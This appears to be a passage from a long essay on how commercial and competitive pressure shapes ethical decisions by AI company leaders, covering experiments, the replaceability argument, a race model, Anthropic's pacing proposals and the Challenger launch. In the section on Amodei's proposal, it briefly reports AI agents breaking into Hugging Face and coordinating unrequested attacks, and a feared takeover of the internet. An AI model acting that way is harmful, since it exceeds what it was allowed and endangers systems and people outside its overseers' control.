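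In an interview (Laroche and Jackall, 2006), Jackall said that bosses demand immediate results while nobody measures responsibility for later ones, and that under these conditions "even smart, well meaning people lose track of things". He put little faith in written codes of ethics, because the energy company Enron had an elaborate one before it collapsed in scandal.

Jackall's evidence has limits. He worked mainly in a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm, and 36 other corporations refused him full access. He studied upper-middle managers, while founders run several of the leading AI companies and cannot easily leave before their mistakes become apparent. By 2009 he was applying his ideas to mortgage lending, universities and city mayors, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against them. His claim about details is easier to test. An auditor could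 compare the test results that reached a chief executive with the ones her staff had.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Many technology companies think of themselves as flatter and more open than the firms Jackall studied. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) examined what happened to staff whose job was to raise ethical concerns at such companies. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on AI ethics, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics staff and agreed with their aims, but three features of company life still prevented the staff from achieving those aims.

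Launches took priority over ethics work. Leaders set release dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money that a fairness check would need. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. A woman the researchers call Sam said that nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams told her they had to get to launch. A former engineer said that no vice-president would back the ethics team if that meant getting in the way of someone's product.

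Companies used metrics to decide whose work counted. One doctoral student interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong. Other staff tried to invent measures of fairness, but engineers asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

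Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on persuasion and on knowing whom to talk to. Reorganisations kept moving those people, which undid what persuasion had achieved. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried.

In the same study, a director at a large company said he had never needed its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting his employer, but a manager whose staff never mention such problems could also believe this.

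The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who talked may have been unusually frustrated, or the worst cases may have gone unreported. The interviewees worked mostly on matters such as fairness, and a danger of mass casualties might get more attention. Still, they asked for changes their leaders had the power to make, including money and staff for ethics work, compulsory reviews early in development, and authority to require changes before a launch. Some said early consultation had worked well.

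### Bargaining over a mouse

Experiments can help show whether a setting changes people or attracts those who already think a certain way, because researchers decide who faces which setting. Interviews cannot separate the two. *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) tested whether trading makes people care less about harm to others. Some participants in Bonn chose alone between receiving €10 and saving a laboratory mouse. The mice were real surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, and participants watched a video of mice dying from gas. Other participants bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. The pairs played ten rounds, one of which counted.

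Of those who decided alone, 46% (57 of 124) gave up the mouse for €10. In the paired market, 72% of sellers (26 of 36) accepted €10 or less. The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reported that when seven buyers faced nine sellers, the share rose to 76% and the average price of a mouse fell to €5.10.

*The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets* (2013) is an exchange of letters in *Science* about Falk and Szech's experiment. Christoph Luetge and Hannes Rusch objected that the moral effects of real markets depend largely on their rules, and that the experiment did not show which alternative to markets would do less damage. Falk and Szech replied that they were not questioning market economies as such, and suggested several reasons for their results: traders see others trading, share the guilt with a partner, and in a large market can tell themselves that someone else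 would make the deal if they did not.

In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) argued that Falk and Szech had the result backwards, because shoppers normally take or leave a fixed price, like the people who decided alone, and rarely haggle over a known sum. They also noted that the share of mice that died was almost the same, at 45.9% for people alone and 47.7% for pairs. Falk and Szech replied that if people had kept their individual standards, both partners would have been willing in only about 21% of pairs (0.459 × 0.459), so the pairs killed far more mice than expected. But a pair could also agree if one partner wanted more than €10 and the other accepted less. The expected share is therefore higher than 21%, and depends on the prices people would have accepted.

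In the earlier experiment, people who decided alone did so only once, while pairs had ten rounds. To test whether this mattered, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) varied the bargaining and the number of rounds separately in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the researchers give 60 francs to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows the share who were willing, at least once, to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

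| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without bargaining | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| With bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition made a significant difference but bargaining did not, which undermines the claim that markets caused the original result. Bartling and colleagues do not, however, rule out that markets erode morals in other ways.

The average hardly changed from round to round, so people did not become steadily more callous. Among those who played ten rounds without bargaining, more than half changed their price at least once. In their strictest round, 42% of these people would take 10 francs or less, about the same share as among people who decided only once, but 89% would in their laxest round. Bartling and colleagues tentatively suggest that a good choice in one round may have made people feel entitled to a worse one in another.

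We cannot infer anything about a chief executive from these percentages, because a chief executive has advisers, a public reputation and far more at stake than a student in a laboratory. But anyone whose resolve varies will give in more often if they face the same temptation more often. If Dunn has an independent 90% chance of holding firm at each release, her chance of holding firm at ten in a row is about 35%. She could protect herself by fixing the rule in advance and letting someone else decide on exceptions.

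### Stock options and product recalls

Stock options can give executives a reason to take gambles that are worth nothing to shareholders. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Suppose that price is $100, the same as today's share price, and a risky plan is equally likely to push the shares up to $150 or down to $50. A shareholder would break even on average. An executive with options would gain $50 per share if the plan worked and lose nothing if it failed, because she doesn't have to buy, so her expected gain is $25 per share.

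Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak asked whether such pay also affects customers' safety. From 2004 to 2011, they followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, which made food, drink, personal care products, medicines and medical devices. They measured how much of each executive's pay came as options over two years, then counted product recalls in the following year (Gilroy, 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*). The count included recalls of products that could cause serious harm or death and products that could cause temporary or reversible illness (Morgenson, 2015, *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*).

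Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options were more likely to have a product recall, and had more recalls. According to a press report quoted in *Stock options* (2016), the probability of a recall increases by 35% when options rise from a quarter to three-quarters of pay. If that is a relative increase, a company with a 10% chance of a recall would then have a 13.5% chance.

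Measuring pay before the recalls makes it less likely that recalls caused the pay, but does not prove that pay caused the recalls. Boards may give executives more stock options when they want a bold strategy, and the strategy itself might lead to more faults. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind* reports that the link was weaker for long-serving executives and that founders were "more or less immune". Adam Wowak suggested that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. Founders also tend to own many shares, so they lose money when the price falls. This exception matters for AI because founders lead Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX. On this evidence, they should be less prone than hired managers to take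 risks for the sake of options.

That is only partly reassuring, because a founder's shares expose her to her company's losses but not to losses that fall on everyone else. A disaster could ruin her, but she could not lose more than she had, even if it hurt many other people.

### The money at stake in AI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed in court that he had a stake in the company worth billions of dollars. Someone with $10 billion in shares loses $100 million on paper if a delay lowers the price by 1%. That loss would not change how the person lives, but the lower price would reduce the wealth of colleagues who may be counting on their shares to buy a house.

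The companies' own commitments are larger still. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that The Information, a technology news outlet, estimated that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of this commits the company for years ahead. If it had to pay the full amount in equal instalments over ten years, it would owe about $1 billion a week, whether or not it had a new model to sell. The $81.3 billion from its November listing would cover about 19 months of these payments. The actual schedule may be quite different. Anthropic can also use the computing power to serve customers of its existing models, so a delayed release would not stop its income.

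Commitments of this size make it more expensive to be cautious later. Anyone judging a rushed release in 2028 would need to look at the contracts leaders signed in 2026, as Thompson did with Abe Beame's earlier jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down, and they insist that greed is not the explanation. Rivals add to the pressure, since a company that falls behind may struggle to pay for what it has ordered.

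Selling shares to the public brings in money and gives leaders new targets. SpaceX listed in June and Anthropic in November, Meta plans to sell non-voting shares, and OpenAI has delayed a share sale. Leaders of listed companies see their share price every day and must explain their results every quarter. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel think goals of this kind can crowd out ethical questions. Listing also forces a company to publish far more about its finances and risks, so outsiders can see some of these pressures.

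None of this shows that a particular AI leader has made a particular decision for money. American federal judges may not hear a case involving a company whose shares they own, even if nobody suspects them of dishonesty, because neither they nor anyone else can be sure how the shares would affect their judgement. The same reasoning supports giving someone with no stake in a launch a say over whether it goes ahead. A leader who plans to give her fortune away needs this check too, because the good she hopes to do with the money gives her another reason to want the launch.

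Wealth can also make it easier to refuse. Many of the employees who exposed corporate fraud lost their jobs and had to start again in another industry, a risk that matters much less to a billionaire. Zuckerberg and Musk could accept lower profits for the sake of safety without fearing that other shareholders would dismiss them. Lower-ranking employees have less freedom, especially if they must stay to receive their shares. Coxon's OpenAI shares may have made it easier for him to leave Anthropic.

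## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

A founder who is rich enough to refuse to build a technology may still believe that refusing would achieve nothing. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each new company presented itself as a safer choice than those already in the lead, and later founders could then cite it as another competitor that would build AI if they did not.

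The replaceability argument is the claim that one's own part does no harm because someone else would do the same or worse. AI founders usually go further and claim that their part does good. In full, the argument runs:

1. The technology will be built whether or not we take part.
2. A more careful builder lowers the risk.
3. Our taking part does not speed up the race.
4. We will stay careful once we are inside.
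5. So we do more good by taking part than by staying out.

### Whether it would come anyway

Leaders who say that a technology is coming anyway may mean that it will come eventually, or that it will come just as soon without them. Only the second claim, if true, would show that their work does not affect when it arrives. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. If a year can reduce the risk that much, a company that brings the technology forward by a year does serious harm, even if a rival would eventually have built it.

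The claim is also more accurate for any one company than for all of them together. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and either of them could say the same about the other two. All three would be right, yet the technology would surely arrive later if all three stopped. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because new technologies develop where the money is and regulation changes where the money goes. Governments can also intervene directly. In June 2026 the White House used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks, as Garekar (2026) recounts in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

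China is the best evidence that someone else would build it anyway. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, if every American company stopped and no Chinese company did, the technology would be delayed by about a year and an authoritarian state would take the lead. But whether China would also slow down depends partly on what the United States offers it, so American leaders should not treat China's choice as fixed.

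A claim of this kind can also stop being true. Rotblat left the atomic bomb project once he learned that there would be no German bomb to forestall, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. A leader who justifies her work by a rival's programme has a duty to keep checking on that programme.

### Whether one more careful company helps

Whether a careful newcomer lowers the risk of disaster depends on how much it speeds up the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI from the existing companies carries a 20% risk of disaster. The newcomer would cut this to 10% if it finished first, and it has a one-in-three chance of doing so. If it joins, the overall risk is ⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 20%, or about 17%, so joining helps. But if the added competition makes everyone hurry, and this raises every company's risk by a quarter, the total is about 21% and joining makes things worse. The newcomer breaks even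 if the hurry raises everyone's risk by a fifth.

Anthropic claims to make its rivals safer too, through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. If the newcomer in the example got its rivals to cut their risk from 20% to 18%, the total risk would fall to about 15%, and the extra hurry would have to raise everyone's risk by 30% to cancel the benefit.

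Amodei writes that a company can do more to raise others' standards if it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and thinks that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals copy the racing as well as the safety practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are too weak to make this a worthwhile trade-off. He also notes Amodei's admission that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep part of its influence.

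Nobody has measured either effect, because there is no comparable industry without Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This is evidence of how fast Anthropic is moving, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals.

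### A mathematical model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined the effect of extra competitors. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

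Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by *d* and chooses a safety level of *s*. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected utility is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is also roughly its expected utility from overtaking. The runner-up does better by overtaking when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below *d*/*e* to avoid being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and a runner-up that minds losing as much as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the runner-up minds losing half as much, the leader can double its safety level and the risk falls to 40%.

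This limit depends on the size of the leader's lead and on the runner-up's enmity, so the leader's good intentions do not change it. A founder who joins the race to be careful may find that her closest rival limits how careful she can be.

The main result is that danger grows with enmity between teams and can grow with the number of teams, because extra teams tend to shrink the leading team's lead over the next. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, that lead is on average one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five, so with full enmity the average risk rises from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger, because teams that know where they stand take more risks.

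These percentages depend on the scale of the model and are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the race to the top, because its teams cannot learn safety from one another, and it assumes that the first AI settles everything. Within those limits, it counts against founding another company and in favour of caution by whoever is ahead, since a team with a lead can give up some speed for safety.

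### Whether the careful company stays careful

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

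Anthropic's founders had used the same replaceability argument to explain why they should start, and the company now used it to explain why it should not promise to stop. Because the argument works equally well at every stage, outsiders can learn little from it about what its users would refuse to do. The pause commitment had shown some of what Anthropic would refuse to do, and it was a good reason to believe that the company would stay careful under pressure.

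A defender can reply that if a company thinks keeping a promise would make the world more dangerous, it is more honest to change the text and explain why, as Anthropic did, than to leave the promise on paper. That is fair, but it means that the people who wrote the promise misjudged what they would be willing to do under competition. Anyone relying on their present intentions should allow for the same mistake.

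### George and the weapons laboratory

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if people should choose whatever leads to the best results. The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked that assumption in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) with a story about a chemist called George.

George has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family suffers because his wife has to work to support them. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably advance the research faster.

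A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good or harm results, would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thought George would be right to refuse. He objected especially to the idea that George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for his own actions. On that view, George must drop the convictions he has built his life around whenever other people's plans make it useful to do so. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest commitments.

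The blunt consequentialist reply is that the people whom the weapons might kill have more at stake than George. If he could save some of them by working slowly, then by refusing the job he puts his integrity ahead of their lives. Peter Railton gave a subtler reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), arguing that a person can ultimately judge how to live by its results without calculating the results of every choice, because firm commitments often lead to better lives and outcomes than constant calculation. By this reasoning, it may be better for George to be someone who never makes weapons, since weapons laboratories would struggle if most chemists refused such work.

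Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a harm when they intentionally take part in the group that causes it, even if it would have happened without them. His main case is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part and almost none of them individually made a difference to the destruction. On this view, George would share accountability for whatever the laboratory did, however slowly he worked.

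George's position is easier to defend than an AI founder's in two ways. He would replace one chemist without adding to the laboratory's staff, whereas Anthropic's founders added a company. He would also do good by working badly, while Anthropic's plan requires it to be among the best in the world at building what it warns about. George's only evidence that a keener chemist is waiting is the word of the man recruiting him. AI leaders know more about their rivals than George could know about his, but they have just as strong a reason to believe what suits them.

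### What people do when they are not decisive

Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech (2020) tested how much this reasoning influences people's choices in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. Participants again chose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a mouse. In one condition, each participant decided alone about one mouse. In the other, groups of eight chose at the same time, and all eight mice died if anyone chose the money. A participant's choice therefore affected whether the mice lived only if the other seven all refused the money.

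Participants in groups chose the money significantly more often than those who decided alone. Their stated beliefs about how likely their own choice was to be decisive were a main driver of the result. A second experiment, about donations to charity, produced the same pattern, and the effect grew when people did it a second time.

The participants' reasoning had some basis. In Falk and Szech's earlier experiment, 46% of those who decided alone took the money. If each of the other seven people in a group did so at that rate, the chance that all seven would refuse is 0.54 to the seventh power, or about 1.3%. Taking the money would then kill about a tenth of a mouse on average (1.3% of eight), compared with one mouse when deciding alone. Someone who cared only about results could reasonably take the money in the group and refuse it alone. But if everyone chose at that rate, more than 99% of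 groups would lose all their mice, even though most members would have saved a mouse if they had decided alone.

AI development resembles the group condition, because one builder is enough to create the technology. But in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) found that people used "if I don't do it, someone else will" as an excuse only where no clear social norm condemned the selfish act. Few people would justify selling nerve gas by saying that a competitor was about to. There is no settled answer on whether a company may train a more capable model before it can control the last one, so leaders have more room for the excuse.

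### When a promise to slow down helps

Participants in the mouse experiment chose without knowing what the others would do. AI leaders can talk to one another in public, and whether this helps depends on what they want. In the table, two companies each choose whether to wait or race. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Company A's result comes first.

| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
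|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Wait | Race | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | Wait | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Race | Race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, A and B, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to wait and get 3 each. A public promise to wait by B's chief executive doesn't change this, because A has no reason to believe it and would race even if it did.

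In the assurance game, each company gets 4 from waiting and 3 from racing if the other waits, but 0 from waiting and 1 from racing if the other races. If A thinks that B will wait with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from waiting and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so waiting is better when *p* is above one-half. A promise from B that raises A's confidence from 40% to 60% can therefore lead both companies to wait, and B then has no reason to break its word.

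Even here, talk is weak evidence. A company that secretly meant to race might make the same promise, because it would get 3 instead of 1 if its rival waited. Promises are more believable when they require a sacrifice or when outsiders can check them, which is one purpose of embedded evaluators. A legal penalty can do more. If it took 2 points from any company that raced, waiting would be the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the other company did.

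The column that describes the AI industry depends on how much leaders value winning alone. A leader who expects the winner to make a safe fortune is in the prisoner's dilemma. One who thinks a rushed system might escape control expects to gain much less from being first. Leaders who say they fear a catastrophe but race anyway may doubt that their rivals would wait, think that only a rival's system would be dangerous, or fear a catastrophe less than they say. A rival's credible promise to wait would remove only the first of these reasons.

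### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei tried to supply that assurance. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He had changed his mind because, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet.

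He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do immediately, even if no other company did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

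Amodei's rivals replied within about a day. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to admit evaluators too, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Musk also said he agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded, writing that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, dismissed the risks as overblown.

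Only Altman's reply contained a specific promise. That promise is some evidence for the race to the top, because a competitor matched a safety commitment within hours. A leader gives up much less by agreeing that the whole industry should slow down, since that agreement binds nobody until the others act.

President Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He called the warnings a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would handicap newer competitors. That view of the companies' interests is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that regulation would ruin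 them.

Sacks also made a better point when he wrote that if unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, the companies should do it and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that caution was in their own interest because they faced huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If he is right about the claims, a company gains less than it seems by racing while others hold back, and the industry is closer to the assurance game. He is certainly right that no law stopped Amodei from slowing Anthropic. But he did not address Amodei's reason for wanting the others to slow down too, which is that one company's restraint does little to reduce the risks its rivals create.

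In late September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Most of the companies' rivals supported a slowdown, but no government was willing to enforce one.

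### What Anthropic then did alone

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing. He proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may help improve the next one, and thresholds that would block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which weakens Sacks's charge that Amodei wants to hobble newcomers. He also wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

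Anthropic took some steps without waiting for Congress. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable, although safety staff may use it during that time. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. It also paused general releases of new frontier models and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, according to Parekh.

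The waiting period Anthropic adopted is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei thinks the law should require. The Straits Times took the gap as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. A more sympathetic explanation is that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone after each model could lose its lead. Amodei says the period may grow. But Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so rivals cannot count on them in the way the assurance game requires.

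The delays also show that the replaceability argument is weakest for whoever is in front. A company that is three months ahead cannot claim to be replaceable until its rivals catch up, because nobody else will build its next model before then, and until then its choice decides when the technology arrives.

### The cases for and against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to the centre's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Campaigners for a pause signed it, as did Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible.

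The critics start from Anthropic's own warnings that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, and point out that the company is racing to build such AI first. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the centre's further charge that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as one of its main advantages. In their view, an ordinary company in the same race would be recognised as racing, whereas Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it go faster by attracting researchers who might otherwise have stayed out, money from investors who want to feel responsible, and trust from legislators. Meanwhile, it has dropped its pause commitment and, the centre says, lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is needed. The belief that one's own dominance serves the greater good is most dangerous when it is sincere, and any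 group that holds it can use the same argument to justify taking more power.

Anthropic's case starts from the premise that several companies and at least one rival state can build powerful AI with or without Anthropic. How dangerous AI turns out to be depends on how its builders train it, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. To show that careful methods work, a company has to build models that people want to use. Anthropic studies dangers in its own models and publishes what it finds. It has persuaded competitors to copy some of its practices, and Amodei says that it has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. It now asks for a law that would let outsiders block its own models. If it stopped alone, the race would continue with one fewer company asking for rules. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if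 it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The two cases address different questions, since a company can be unsafe by any reasonable standard and still make the world less dangerous than it would be without that company. The statement does not compare Anthropic with its rivals, most of which do worse on the written evidence. It also does not say what Anthropic should do instead, probably because signatories who want a halt could not have agreed on that with those who want more speed. Its complaint that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair about the pause commitment, because the company published its reasons. Anthropic's case does not rebut the charge that the company speeds up the race. Amodei admits that it does, and relies on his own view of the company's record to conclude that the benefits are larger.

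Choosing between moral theories would not settle this. Railton defends judging by results and Kutz holds people accountable for taking part even when they make no difference, yet both signed the statement. A consequentialist who thinks Anthropic speeds up its rivals more than it improves them has as much reason to object as Williams's George.

If rivals follow Anthropic in adopting waiting periods, the case for the race to the top will be stronger. If they instead use its six-week wait to overtake it, Anthropic will have to choose again between its lead and its caution. Its promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible is harder to test, because the people who would have to recognise the evidence own much of the company. Outsiders could hold them to the promise more easily if Anthropic said in advance which findings would make it stop.

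## Warnings that leaders overrode

On the evening of 27 January 1986, the engineers responsible for the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets advised NASA not to launch if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C). About two hours later, their managers withdrew the limit. *Challenger* took off the next morning in near-freezing weather and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

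Leaders at Boeing and OpenAI have since gone ahead with projects that people inside their companies had questioned. Some of those warnings were vaguer than the shuttle engineers', and some never reached senior leaders, which affects how much blame those leaders deserve.

### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters in sections. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between sections. When a booster ignited, the pressure opened the joint slightly, and the rings had to spring out at once to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold rubber springs back slowly. In Thiokol's laboratory tests, a ring at 100°F (38°C) kept contact with the metal, while one at 75°F (24°C) lost contact for 2.4 seconds. A ring at 50°F (10°C) still had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

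Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, had warned his managers in July 1985 that leaving the joint as it was could lead to "a catastrophe of the highest order". That October his colleague Robert Ebeling wrote a memo about the repair team's lack of support, which began with the word "HELP!" The most soot had leaked past a seal on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F. The engineers expected the seals to be below 30°F (−1°C) when *Challenger* launched.

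Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, proposed the 53°F limit to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center by teleconference. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, replied that the data did not support it, because soot had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. He objected to setting a new rule on the eve of a launch and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it.

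Thiokol's team asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

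In the fax giving their reasons, the managers admitted that cold would make the rings harder and slower to seal. They called the flight data on temperature inconclusive and relied on a safety margin. A ring could lose three times as much material as on the 53°F flight and still seal, they wrote, and if the first ring failed, the second should seal. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so a vice-president in Utah signed instead.

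A presidential commission under William Rogers traced the disaster to a failed seal in the right-hand booster. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know about the 53°F advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. Mulloy told the commission that he had been testing the engineers' reasoning, as his job required, and saw no need to tell his superiors about a question he considered settled. But Lund testified that contractors normally had to prove a launch was safe, whereas that night his team found itself trying to prove it was unsafe, and could not.

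The engineers could have made a stronger case from records they already had. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission also counted the undamaged flights and found that seals had shown heat damage on all four launches below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 launches would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because the people who chose the 65°F cutoff already knew what pattern they were looking for.

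After McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission what had happened in the teleconference, Thiokol moved them to lesser work. Rogers and members of Congress protested, and the company later put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. NASA did not fly another shuttle until September 1988.

### How damage became normal

The commission's findings suggest that managers under schedule pressure knowingly risked other people's lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find something similar when she began studying the launch, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules, and that this was more disturbing.

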